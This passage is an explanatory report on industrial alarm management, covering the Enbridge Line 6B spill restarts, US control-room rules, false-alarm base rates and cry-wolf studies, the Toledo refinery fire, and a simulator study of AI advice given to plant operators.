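**The second restart.** At 6:35 a shift lead called the on-call supervisor, with the analyst on the line. The supervisor thought they could either treat the alarms as a leak or treat them as column separation and try again. When the shift lead asked whether the alarm was valid, the analyst called it false because column separation made the model unreliable. That conclusion did not follow, since an unreliable alarm is not evidence for or against a leak, but the procedure treated "false" as clearance to pump.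 The supervisor said, "To me it sounds like you need to try again and monitor it."

The Sarnia terminal operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak that morning and that the analyst had dismissed it. The night operator restarted the line at about 7:20. More leak alarms began at 7:36, the pressure never rose above 4 psi, and he stopped the line at 7:52.

The morning operator questioned the missing volume, looked back through the data to the previous evening, and found the pressure collapse at Marshall. At 10:16 a shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether someone should walk the line. The manager doubted this was necessary, reasoning that people would have noticed a rupture and phoned, and agreed to a third start. People had been phoning the emergency services about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had not traced it to the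 pipeline. At 11:17 a gas utility worker called Edmonton to report oil in a creek, and a minute later staff closed the valves on either side of the break.

The line spilled an estimated 843,444 gallons. The two restarts accounted for about 683,436 gallons, or 81%. On those figures, about 160,000 gallons would have spilled if nobody had restarted the line. By July 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

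The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the "de facto team leader", although he had no authority over the operator, and that staff gave his interpretation more weight than the zero pressure on their own screens. According to interviews in the factual report, the night operator, who was also running three other lines, never looked at the pressure trends and expected the shift leads and the analyst to do so. One shift lead said they had looked, but only as far back as 4 a.m. The analyst said examining the pressures was the operator's job.

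Acknowledgement played a small but important part in this. When the day operator acknowledged the first alarms, they disappeared from the panel the night shift would see. They were still in the historical data, but nobody on that shift searched back that far.

Enbridge later introduced written records of shift handovers, added two technical specialists to the control room and installed more flow meters. It also limited analysts to stating whether an alarm was valid. This stops analysts from proposing a restart, which the NTSB had criticised, but the verdict of "false" had itself allowed the second restart. An operator who hears only the verdict is less likely to notice that the reason behind it is weak.

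Enbridge's *Semi-Annual Report* (2018), filed under a court-approved settlement, has one appendix on leak alarms and another listing the times when staff temporarily suspended the model. Acknowledgement logs cannot identify these suspensions, because a suspended model raises no alarms for anyone to acknowledge.

### What US pipeline rules require

The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), had already issued a control-room rule when Line 6B broke. *Pipeline Safety* (2009) announced the rule in December 2009, but companies had until August 2011 to write their procedures. The version for liquid pipelines, eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, calls the company the "operator" and the person at the console the "controller".

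The company has to define what a controller may decide and must do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, including when someone else notices the problem first. It also has to define the roles and qualifications of anyone with authority to direct or overrule the controller's technical actions.

The company must have a written plan for managing alarms. Every month it must identify safety-related points that gave false alarms, had their alarms inhibited, or spent longer than the work required off the system's scan or on manually entered values. At least once a year it must check alarm settings, review the plan, and monitor each controller's workload to ensure they have enough time to analyse alarms and react.

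The company must record each change of controller and specify what information the two people exchange at shift handover. According to PHMSA's slides, the record should also show clearly when responsibility passed. PHMSA also describes two difficult cases there, the period when both controllers are present and the minute or two when one steps away. Since January 2018, companies have also had to train controllers together with the people who would work with them in an emergency, as the NTSB had recommended after Marshall.

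The rule applies to most control rooms that run pipelines. PHMSA's *Control Room Management FAQs* (2018) confirm that it applies even if the control room is in a different state from the pipeline. Some gas companies are exempt from most of the parallel gas rule, chiefly distributors with fewer than 250,000 service connections and operators of transmission lines without a compressor station. Herrin (2016) notes in *Control Room Management*, a presentation for the Texas regulator, that liquid pipelines have no such exemptions.

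The liquid rule does not mention model alarms. Its monthly and yearly reviews would seem to cover a safety-related leak alarm that reaches the controller through the control system. An alert that a model emails to an analyst is much harder to fit under any clause. The clause on people who can direct or overrule controllers might also not have covered Enbridge's analyst, who had great influence but no formal authority. The team-training requirement comes closer to covering the analyst, because it applies to anyone the company expects to work with controllers.

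A separate federal rule does cover leak-detection models. As the NTSB described it in 2012, the rule required companies to follow a recommended practice from the American Petroleum Institute (API) on operating and testing such models, keeping records and training staff. API wrote in its guidance that a leak-model alarm was probably the most complex alarm a controller would face, and that staff should evaluate each one individually rather than assume it had the same cause as the last. It left the evaluation to the controller, "or perhaps jointly with a CPM [computational pipeline monitoring] support person", but did not specify who decides if the two disagree. Enbridge had a support person, but still nobody was clearly responsible for the judgement.

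### A compressor at 3 a.m.

The same gap can occur with a far less dramatic fault. Suppose a refinery has a model that watches a large compressor, and the plant has classed the model's output as an alert. At 03:00 the model detects that a bearing at 85°C is warming unusually fast, by half a degree a minute. The ordinary alarm is set at 95°C, which the bearing will reach at 03:20, and the compressor will trip at 105°C, at 03:40. The standby compressor takes 25 minutes to bring into service, so somebody has to start it by 03:15 to avoid losing production.

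The alert appears silently in the console operator's notification list and also goes to an engineer at a remote monitoring centre. At 03:04 the engineer opens it, recognises the pattern of a failing bearing and clicks "acknowledge", meaning "I have seen this". The engineer can't start the standby machine and assumes that the operator, who can, is looking at the same alert.

The operator notices the alert at 03:07. It is already marked as acknowledged because the two systems share their status. The operator assumes the specialist is dealing with it and will call if there is anything to do. Neither phones the other.

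The ordinary alarm sounds at 03:20. The operator acknowledges it within seconds and acts promptly, but the standby compressor can't be ready before 03:45. The running compressor trips at 03:40 unless the operator reduces its load and accepts the lost production.

The log would make the response look good, with an alert raised at 03:00 and acknowledged at 03:04, and an alarm raised and acknowledged at 03:20. Both people did what the system required of them. The mistake came earlier, when the plant classed a warning that needed action within 15 minutes as an alert and sent it to two people without making either responsible for it.

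Copying the alert to more people would not help, because each recipient might assume that someone else is dealing with it. The plant needs to distinguish who has seen the alert, who has accepted responsibility for it, and who will act on the equipment, which a single acknowledgement does not do. In this case the operator should own the alert from the start, because only the operator can start the standby machine. The engineer should phone with a diagnosis. If the operator has not accepted the alert by, say, 03:05, it should go to the shift supervisor. Ownership should transfer only when the other person accepts it, as in a shift handover.

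If a bearing will last another three weeks, the reliability engineer can take the alert in the morning, and the operator need not see it. The same model can produce both urgent and non-urgent alerts, so the plant may have to route them by the time left to act rather than by model.

### When software acknowledges

Some systems can acknowledge an alarm automatically. The software only changes the alarm's status, which is not an acknowledgement in the IEC's sense because no operator has recognised the alarm. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the status change hides.

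One form of automatic acknowledgement marks an alarm as acknowledged when it clears. This can be reasonable for a fixed-limit alarm that needs no further response, because the measurement has returned to its normal range. But a model alarm clears when the residual shrinks, which may happen because the fault has gone or because the model can no longer detect it. On Line 6B, the first leak alarm cleared within minutes because the flow had stopped, although the pipe was still open. Automatic acknowledgement would have removed that alarm from the panel without anyone having to look at it.

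In another version, the software acknowledges repeated alarms. If a detector flickers around its threshold and raises the same alert forty times in an hour, a person gains nothing by acknowledging each one. The software can reasonably group them, as long as the first stays visible and any worsening counts as a new alert. But a careless definition of "repeat" could be dangerous. Enbridge's 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour alarms came from the same model on the same line, so a program might have merged them, even though together they showed that the imbalance was persisting.

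In the most ambitious version, software determines an alarm's cause and dismisses those it classifies as false. API's guidance, as the NTSB quoted it, called automatic evaluation of a leak alarm's cause "desirable". Line 6B suggests that such software would need to check more than whether the model showed vapour. A program that checked only that would have dismissed the alarms, as the analysts did. The analysts' flowchart also required them to examine the flow and pressure trends before concluding that there was column separation, and the NTSB's factual report found that these trends contained enough evidence to confirm a leak. A program that followed the whole flowchart, or just counted the three leak triggers, could have raised the right alarm at 6:03 p.m.

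Automatic acknowledgement is defensible when the notification needs no response from the operator, or when evidence independent of the model shows that the response is no longer needed. For example, if a crew has a permit to dismantle a compressor, software can close that machine's vibration alerts until the permit ends, because the work is expected to cause them. Even then, suppression by design is often better, since it doesn't imply that anyone saw the alert. If the fault is real and somebody has to act, the software may sort, group and forward the alarm, but a person should have to accept it.

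The log also has to record that the software acted, along with the rule it applied, the version and the data it used. If the program acknowledges alarms under the operator's sign-on, an investigator cannot tell which alarms a person saw. A thousand such acknowledgements in under a second would also lower the plant's average response time and make an inattentive control room appear to respond quickly.

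## How do false alarms change what operators do?

The likelihood that a model's alarm is true depends on both the model's accuracy and how often the fault occurs. If the fault is rare, even a good model gives mostly false alarms. People who work with such alarms tend to respond to fewer of them or respond later.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a fault occurs ten times a year and a model checks for it every ten minutes, making 52,560 checks. The model catches 95% of the faults, so it raises 9.5 true alarms a year on average, counting one check per fault. If it also gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks, that adds about 526 false alarms. Only 1.8% of all its alarms are then true. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

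PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Here h is the share of faults the model catches, p is the chance that a check coincides with a fault (10 in 52,560), and f is the false-positive rate, the share of fault-free checks that set off an alarm.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 526 | 9.5 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 53 | 9.5 | 15% |
| 0.018% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
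| 0.002% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

For an alarm to have an even chance of being true, the model can give at most one false alarm in about 5,500 checks. Catching more faults would hardly help, since at a false-positive rate of 1%, only 1.9% of alarms would be true even if the model caught all ten faults. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that designers typically keep it low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

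The same model would have a lower PPV on a more reliable machine. If the fault occurred once a year, the PPV at a 1% false-positive rate would drop to about 0.2%. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) used this effect in their experiments for *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. Their simulated alarm caught 80% of faulty items and gave false alarms on 40% of good ones in every condition. They raised the PPV from 10% to 90% by changing only the share of items that were faulty, from roughly 5% to 82%.

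The 526 false alarms come to about ten a week, which is few compared with the 150 alarms a day that one operator can handle. The experience they give the operator matters more than the added workload. If four crews take turns at the console, each crew gets about 130 false alarms a year and two or three true ones, which come five months apart on average.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

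People who have had many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is a broader term, because true alarms that need no action can cause it too.

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other students answered all of the alarms or none of them.

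Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true works badly if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, an operator who responds to a random quarter of them catches a quarter of the faults and makes the right decision 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be the right decision 75% of the time, but the operator would miss every fault.

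In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students worked at a simplified simulation of a chemical plant's control room. They did sums to order chemicals while an automatic quality check flagged containers that might be faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to send a flagged container for rework, and they could not check whether the alarm was right. The researchers told them what share of alarms were correct (the PPV). When the PPV was 10%, the students ended up answering about 16% of alarms, while at 70% and 90% they answered nearly all of them.

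Students varied widely around these averages. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in that experiment when fewer than half were true, because a missed fault and an unnecessary rework cost the same two points. In a plant the costs usually differ, and responding is worthwhile on average if:

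PPV × cost of a missed fault > (1 − PPV) × cost of an unnecessary response

At a PPV of 1.8%, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than 55 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. If the response is a two-minute look at a trend and the fault could wreck a compressor, the operator should look every time. If the response is to shut down the unit, the operator should usually get more evidence first.

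The cry-wolf effect almost vanished in the second experiment, in which 80 other students could check each container, which took about eight seconds. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. They did worse with more reliable alarms, getting 82% right when 70% of alarms were true and 87% right when 90% were true, because they acted on many of these alarms without checking.

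Checking took time from the other task. In the groups with a PPV of 50% or less, students sent about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. In a third experiment, making the check take 14 seconds changed little. In a fourth, which added another task, the benefit of being able to check depended on workload. So an operator may cope with a model that is usually wrong by checking each alarm on a quiet shift, but may stop checking during an upset.

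Operators may not check even when they can. On Line 6B, the night operator never looked at the pressure trends, although they were available all night.

### Acting on the alarm and trusting its silence

Operators comply with an alarm when they act on it, and rely on it when they trust its silence and attend to something else in the meantime. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed faults should reduce only reliance. A detector that often sounds when nothing is wrong may still catch every fault, in which case operators can still trust its silence.

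Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the effects of false alarms and missed faults on 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alert. A second had a perfect alert that sounded whenever the gauge left its safe range. The third group's alert sounded for all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

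The false alarms reduced compliance. Students with the perfect alert responded to a true alarm in 0.41 seconds, while those with the false alarms took 1.69 seconds, which was slower than the 0.91 seconds taken by students with no alert at all. Faults that the alert missed didn't slow the response to the alarms that did sound.

The false alarms also reduced reliance. While the alert was silent, students in the false-alarm group followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alert, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Their alert had never missed a fault, so the extra monitoring did not help them. The alert was right 56% of the time, far more often than the model with a PPV of 1.8%.

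Manzey and colleagues did not find this second effect. Their students trusted the silence of an alarm that seldom missed a fault, however many false alarms it gave. But the researchers varied how common faults were, which changed the reliability of both the alarms and the silences, so the experiment was not well suited to separating the two. Dixon's team ran a better test by adding false alarms while keeping misses at zero, though they had only about eight students per group.

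Lower reliance can be useful. Students whose alert missed most faults watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the faults it missed. Similarly, an operator who distrusts a model and watches the trends has some protection if the model stops working.

### What happens outside the laboratory

Air-traffic controllers don't fit the laboratory pattern, in which operators learn to distrust an alarm that is often false. Their software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or react later, which would have been signs of distrust. Many controllers had acted before the alert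 sounded.

The most likely explanation is that controllers were already watching the aircraft. An alert about two planes they have followed for several minutes adds little to what they know, and they can judge it quickly. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of upper airspace in West Africa, also describes controllers using other tools, such as a check for conflicting flight plans, to anticipate problems, but it warns that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard them. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect, and a positive predictive value of 53% is high for an alarm about a rare event.

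A console operator can't follow thousands of measurements the way an air traffic controller follows aircraft. What happened at Solvay's chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, looks much more like the laboratory results. Three Solvay engineers, Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, report that operators had three or four pages of stale alarms on their screens and had begun to ignore alarms. Most alarms had the highest priority by default. The plant had left the horn disabled since commissioning because of constant nuisance alarms, so new alarms made no sound. Utility equipment sometimes shut down unnoticed, which interrupted production.

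Many of these alarms were probably accurate. A common one was for low pressure at the outlet of a pump that someone had switched off. The pressure was low, but the operator didn't need to respond. A plant that counts only inaccurate alarms as false will overestimate how useful its alarms are to operators. The better measure is the share of alarms that needed a response.

Few plants can tell directly from their logs what share of alarms needed no action, because an acknowledgement doesn't show whether the operator needed to act. The logs do contain indirect evidence, such as alarms that repeat every few seconds or stay active for weeks. Solvay's engineers cut the alarm load by 84%, which suggests that most of it had been unnecessary, though the cut doesn't prove that every alarm they removed was useless.

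### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed Ben and Max Morrissey, two brothers who worked there. The fire followed nearly 12 hours of alarm flood. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs that day's alarms in unusual detail.

In the morning, a leak and an emergency shutdown in one unit caused a disturbance that spread to the crude distillation tower. By late afternoon, a drum that collected naphtha, a light, flammable liquid, from the top of the tower was overfilling. At 5:41 p.m. a console operator opened a valve to send the naphtha to another unit, from which it overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers outside tried to drain that drum, and at 6:46 p.m. the escaping naphtha caught fire. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the refinery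 released more than 23,000 pounds of naphtha and suffered about $597 million in damage, including loss of use.

One operator normally staffed the console that received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, about five a minute. From 7 a.m. on, all but two of the ten-minute periods had at least ten alarms. The highest count on the night shift was 281 in ten minutes.

The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m., and its colour marked it as high priority. A console operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, just after a second alarm showed that the level had risen further. During those seven minutes the console received 55 alarms.

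Another alarm signaled high flow into the fuel gas drum from the unit that was overflowing, which pointed to the source of the problem. It was the most frequent alarm of the final 75 minutes and sounded 22 times in one minute. The Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m., 18 minutes after the fire started. Earlier, an operator had shelved two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha.

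The Board concluded that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by distracting the operators and delaying their responses. The timing and one operator's recollection of "feeling very overwhelmed" support this. It is harder to know whether the crew would have found the cause without the flood, because the refinery had not effectively told its console operators about a 2019 incident in which naphtha overflowed into the same drum.

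This was a different problem from the cry-wolf effect. Alarms came every few seconds, too fast for anyone to investigate each one, so the crew could miss the important ones even without a history of false alarms. A model with a high PPV would not have solved this problem. An anomaly detector trained on normal operation would probably have made it worse, since hardly anything in those units was normal that day.

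The refinery's usual alarm figures showed little sign of trouble. In January 2022 the console averaged 4.85 alarms an hour and was in flood 0.18% of the time, both within industry targets. On the day of the fire it averaged 254.5 an hour. ISA-18.2's target is less than 1% of time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. Because 1% of a month is about seven hours, a console can meet the target even if one crew spends almost a whole shift in a flood. The Board asked ISA to add targets for individual floods, including a peak rate. EEMUA's guide already had targets for the period after an upset, and described 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with".

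### Showing how likely an alarm is to be true

One proposed remedy for the cry-wolf effect is to show the operator how likely each alarm is to be true. A likelihood display might use red for a probable fault and yellow for a possible one, instead of one red light for everything above the threshold.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared three displays using the same simulated plant. Each of the 44 students used one display to inspect 100 containers, 30 of them faulty, and had no way to check the alerts. All three displays gave 68 alerts and differed only in how they graded them.

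| Display | Alert | Share true | Number given | Number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

With the graded displays, students answered every red alert and made fewer unnecessary repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faults. On the two-level display, this was because the red alerts contained about 14 faults and the yellow ones about 15. Answering all the red alerts and 12 random yellow ones would catch 17 or 18 faults, only slightly more than the 16 or so caught by answering 38 random alerts on the single-level display. Although grading improved the response to red alerts, it gave students a reason to ignore yellow ones.

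The students with three levels answered most amber alerts and almost no yellow ones, so they may have treated yellow as normal. In that case, a plain alarm with a higher threshold might work as well. The same laboratory later tested this on 60 students, and those with the higher-threshold alarm missed the fewest faults overall, even though their alarm missed more faults than the other systems.

Other results on likelihood displays are mixed. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey found that a likelihood display improved trust, compliance and performance on both the alarm task and the other task people were doing. It worked best when people could also check the alerts. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from likelihood alerts.

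Such a display would also be hard to make accurate in a plant, where faults are far rarer than 30 in 100. If the model that checks for a fault occurring ten times a year were to catch half of the faults with red alerts, and those alerts were to be right 88% of the time, it could give only about two false red alerts every three years. It would give fewer than six red alerts a year in total, so the plant would need several years of records to find out whether they really were right 88% of the time. Until then, the operator would see the model's confidence without knowing whether it was justified.

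### Removing bad alarms without AI

A plant can also reduce the number of useless alarms, often without a new model. Solvay's team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months. It linked the low-pressure alarm to the pump's running status, so stopping the pump no longer triggered the alarm. Afterwards, operators had 10 to 12 active alarms at a time instead of several pages, and the plant turned the horn back on. Scofield and colleagues say operators now pay more attention to the alarms they get.

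The team met twice a month for at most five and a half hours. This left less than half a minute per alarm on average, so the team must have dealt with many similar alarms together. Grouping them makes the work more manageable, but the record for any one alarm may reflect little thought about that alarm.

Emerson claims to have helped cut alarms by more than 95% at Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery in Romania. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) reports that operators there routinely faced alarm floods, with some alarms chattering and others permanently active. Software identified the alarms responsible for most of the load. Staff then examined how alarms behaved during steady running, start-up and disturbances, and tested changes to limits, priorities and suppression. These are conventional methods, and the result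 is plausible if a few faulty alarms caused most of the volume.

But a 95% cut in alarms could be very helpful or dangerous, and the dashboard would show much the same reduction either way. Suppose engineers cut the 526 false alarms from the earlier example by 95% and kept all the true ones. About 26 false alarms would remain, and the PPV would rise from 1.8% to 27%. If they instead suppressed 95% of all alarms, true and false alike, the PPV would stay at 1.8%, and the operator would get a true alarm about once every two years.

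In the 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, the console received 765 alarms from 203 tags, or about 102 every ten minutes. Six tags produced 47.2% of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable. They would not have ended it, though. Silencing those six tags completely would have left about 54 alarms every ten minutes, and letting each of the 203 tags sound only once would have left 27, still well above the usual flood threshold of ten.

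Silencing the noisiest tags would also have removed the alarm about flow into the fuel gas drum. A deadband or a delay is safer because it can keep the first alarm and drop the repeats. The refinery could have reduced the alarm rate further only by automatically suppressing groups of irrelevant alarms or by taking the unit out of normal operation. The Board thought that shutting the unit down, or recirculating its contents, would probably have given the crew a chance to catch up.

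The Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery, has since revised its alarm policy. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the company measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly and reviews each case where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

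## What do operators do when the AI advises them?

When an alarm sounds, the operator has to find the cause and choose a response. Software that recommends a response takes over part of that work, which saves time if the advice is right but can make things worse if it is wrong. Researchers in Turin and Dublin have tested AI advice in a simulated chemical plant, but nearly all of the advice was good. The evidence on bad advice comes mainly from medicine.

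### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers operate a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25.

The researchers divided them into four groups, each with one more kind of support than the one before:

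- The baseline group had every alarm and paper procedures.
- The rationalised-alarm group also had paper procedures, but the system filtered out non-critical alarms. This is narrower than the full review that standards call rationalisation.
- The on-screen group had the filtered alarms and read the procedures on a display.
- The AI group had all of this plus a panel of AI advice.

Every participant faced the same three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to switch to manual control and set the nitrogen flow. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed. The participant had to switch to a backup, which took two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime to keep the tank pressure from falling too far. The hardest was a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. The participant had to keep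 the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, during an alarm flood, while a colleague in the field dealt with the cause.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe how the software produced its advice. It detected a fault by finding readings that contradicted each other. For example, if automatic nitrogen control was on but the flow was low, it concluded that the control valve had failed. It then compared the possible actions using a dynamic influence diagram, a model of the plant that combines physical equations with probabilities and updates over time. The diagram gives each action a an expected utility:

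EU(a) = Σ P(h | e) × U(a, h)

Here h is a possible state of the plant, P(h | e) is its probability given the readings e, and U(a, h) is how good the result would be if the operator took action a in that state. The software recommended the action with the highest total. When the pressure control failed, it recommended switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error on the simulator, gave an exact figure of 5.6. The panel showed this figure only if it fell within the diagram's range.

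The panel also had its own acknowledge button, which blinked whenever the advice changed. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), participants who agreed to follow the advice had to press this button first. A log that mixed these presses with alarm acknowledgements would be easy to misread.

### What the advice changed

The fairest test of the AI compares the AI group with the on-screen group, because they differed only in the advice panel. Each p-value below, taken from Amazu and colleagues' test tables, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the panel had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

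| AI group compared with on-screen group | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.153) |
| Time to recover | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Not measured |
| Alarms raised | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p = 0.008) | No significant difference (p = 0.386) |
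| Alarms acknowledged | Fewer (p = 0.026) | No significant difference (p = 0.512) | More (p = 0.018) |
| Severity of the outcome | No difference (p = 1) | Milder (p = 0.004) | No significant difference (p = 0.276) |
| Failed runs | No difference (p = 1) | No difference (p = 1) | No significant difference (p = 0.176) |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues give average response times for what appear to be the same two groups. When the pressure control failed, participants with AI advice first acted 107 seconds after the fault began, compared with 276 seconds for those without it. When the nitrogen supply failed, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds.

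Some of this gain probably came from earlier warning rather than from better or faster decisions. Timing started at the fault for both groups, but the panel could identify the fault before any alarm sounded, while the group without the panel might see nothing wrong until the low-pressure alarm. The experiment had no third group with an early alert but no advice, so its results can't separate the effect of the early warning from that of the advice.

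Faster action also did not lead to fewer failures. Nearly everyone coped with the failed pressure control, with or without AI, so there was little room for improvement. When the nitrogen supply failed, the AI group had milder consequences, such as less air entering the tank, but not significantly fewer failed runs.

### Why the advice helped less in the alarm flood

In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms than the on-screen group and did not do significantly better on any measure.

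The AI group may have done worse on one measure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report an average "response time" of 680 seconds with AI and 788 without. For the alarm flood, Amazu and colleagues define this measure as the time of the participant's last action before the temperature ran away, with 18 minutes as the best possible score. On that definition, the lower figure means the AI group lost control nearly two minutes sooner, not that it responded faster. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.06 in one paper and 0.08 in the other), so it is weak evidence of harm and should not count as a benefit.

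The type of task may explain the result. For the first two faults, the participant could carry out the advice in a few steps, such as switching to manual and entering 5.6, but holding the reactor temperature took constant adjustment. Abbas and colleagues show that the software's recommended setting rose and fell in waves, with abrupt changes, so a participant following it had to keep copying new numbers while dealing with the alarms. An earlier version of their paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), notes that participants found it hard to follow the recommendations precisely in this situation.

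The groups were also too small to rule out a real benefit. With 21 people in each, an improvement in the success rate from 35% to 55% would have been statistically significant only about one time in four.

Filtering the alarms helped more in the flood than adding AI did. The rationalised-alarm group had fewer failed runs than the baseline group (p = 0.034) and kept control for longer (p = 0.002). The first result is fragile because Amazu and colleagues ran 96 tests across the three comparisons between groups and report no correction for multiple testing. About five of those tests would be significant by chance even if none of the support had any effect. The longer time in control is stronger evidence, though it partly measures the same thing as the failures. The speed gains from AI in the two simpler faults would remain significant even after a strict correction.

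The researchers' two statistical models disagree about which kind of support worked best in the flood:

| Estimated chance of success in the alarm flood | Baseline | Rationalised alarms | On-screen procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In the Bayesian network, people did best with filtered alarms and paper procedures, while in the regression they did best with AI. The results differ largely because the regression numbers the groups 1 to 4 and fits a single coefficient, which pushes its estimates to rise or fall steadily with each added tool. If filtering helped and the on-screen procedures then hurt, the regression could hardly show it. The Bayesian network can fit such a pattern more easily, so its ranking is more believable, but with only 21 people, neither model provides good evidence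 that AI advice made things worse.

Amazu and colleagues' summary table is less reliable than the statistical test tables behind it. For example, it shows a difference in acknowledgements between the rationalised-alarm and on-screen groups when pressure control failed, where p was 0.96, but leaves out the drop in acknowledgements during the alarm flood, where p was 0.005.

### What the logs predicted

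Amazu and colleagues also tried to use the simulator's logs to predict which runs would fail. They wanted measures that a real control system already records, so that a plant would not need to fit its operators with eye trackers or sensors.

The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of runs correctly. It identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of the runs it marked as failures were failures. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the faults differed so much in difficulty. Based on the network's estimates, predicting failure for every alarm-flood run and success for all the others would be right about 82% of the time.

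The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by which fault the participant faced. But an overheating reactor sets off more alarms, so a high count is partly a result of failing. The researchers also counted alarms over the whole run, so a supervisor would not have the final count while there was still time to help.

The time participants took to first act had no predictive value in either model, yet it was one of the measures on which the AI made the clearest difference. A plant that evaluated an advisory system by reaction time alone could therefore report a large improvement even if no fewer upsets got out of hand.

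Acknowledgements had a modest link with failure in the Bayesian network, and the regression dropped them. The group comparisons show why they are hard to use:

- With the failed pressure control, the AI group acknowledged fewer alarms than the on-screen group because fewer alarms sounded. Here a lower count went with better handling.
- In the alarm flood, the rationalised-alarm group acknowledged more alarms than the baseline group and failed less often. Here a higher count went with better handling.
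- In the same flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms than the on-screen group, with no clear change in failures.

Amazu and colleagues describe acknowledging many alarms as a possible sign that someone has not recognised the critical one, but later treat a high number of acknowledgements as a sign of good alarm management. Either can be true, because a participant who acknowledges forty alarms may be working through them carefully or clearing the screen to stop the flashing.

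### Did the advice make people less aware?

During each run, Mietkiewicz and colleagues asked participants about the state of the plant and what would happen next. The AI group scored significantly lower overall, and specifically on monitoring the plant and on intervening. Planning scores did not differ significantly. In a questionnaire after each run, both groups gave similar ratings of their own awareness, so if awareness did fall, participants may not have noticed.

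Eye-tracking results from Abbas and colleagues are consistent with this. Participants with AI looked more at the suggestions and less at the written procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that working through a procedure takes longer but gives a better understanding of the situation. For example, an operator who reads "switch to manual, set 5.6" can enter the number without learning why the flow was low.

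The result is less clear within the AI group, where participants who acknowledged the advice more often tended to score higher on awareness. They should have scored lower if following advice simply replaced thinking. Perhaps the more attentive participants kept up with both the plant and the panel, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

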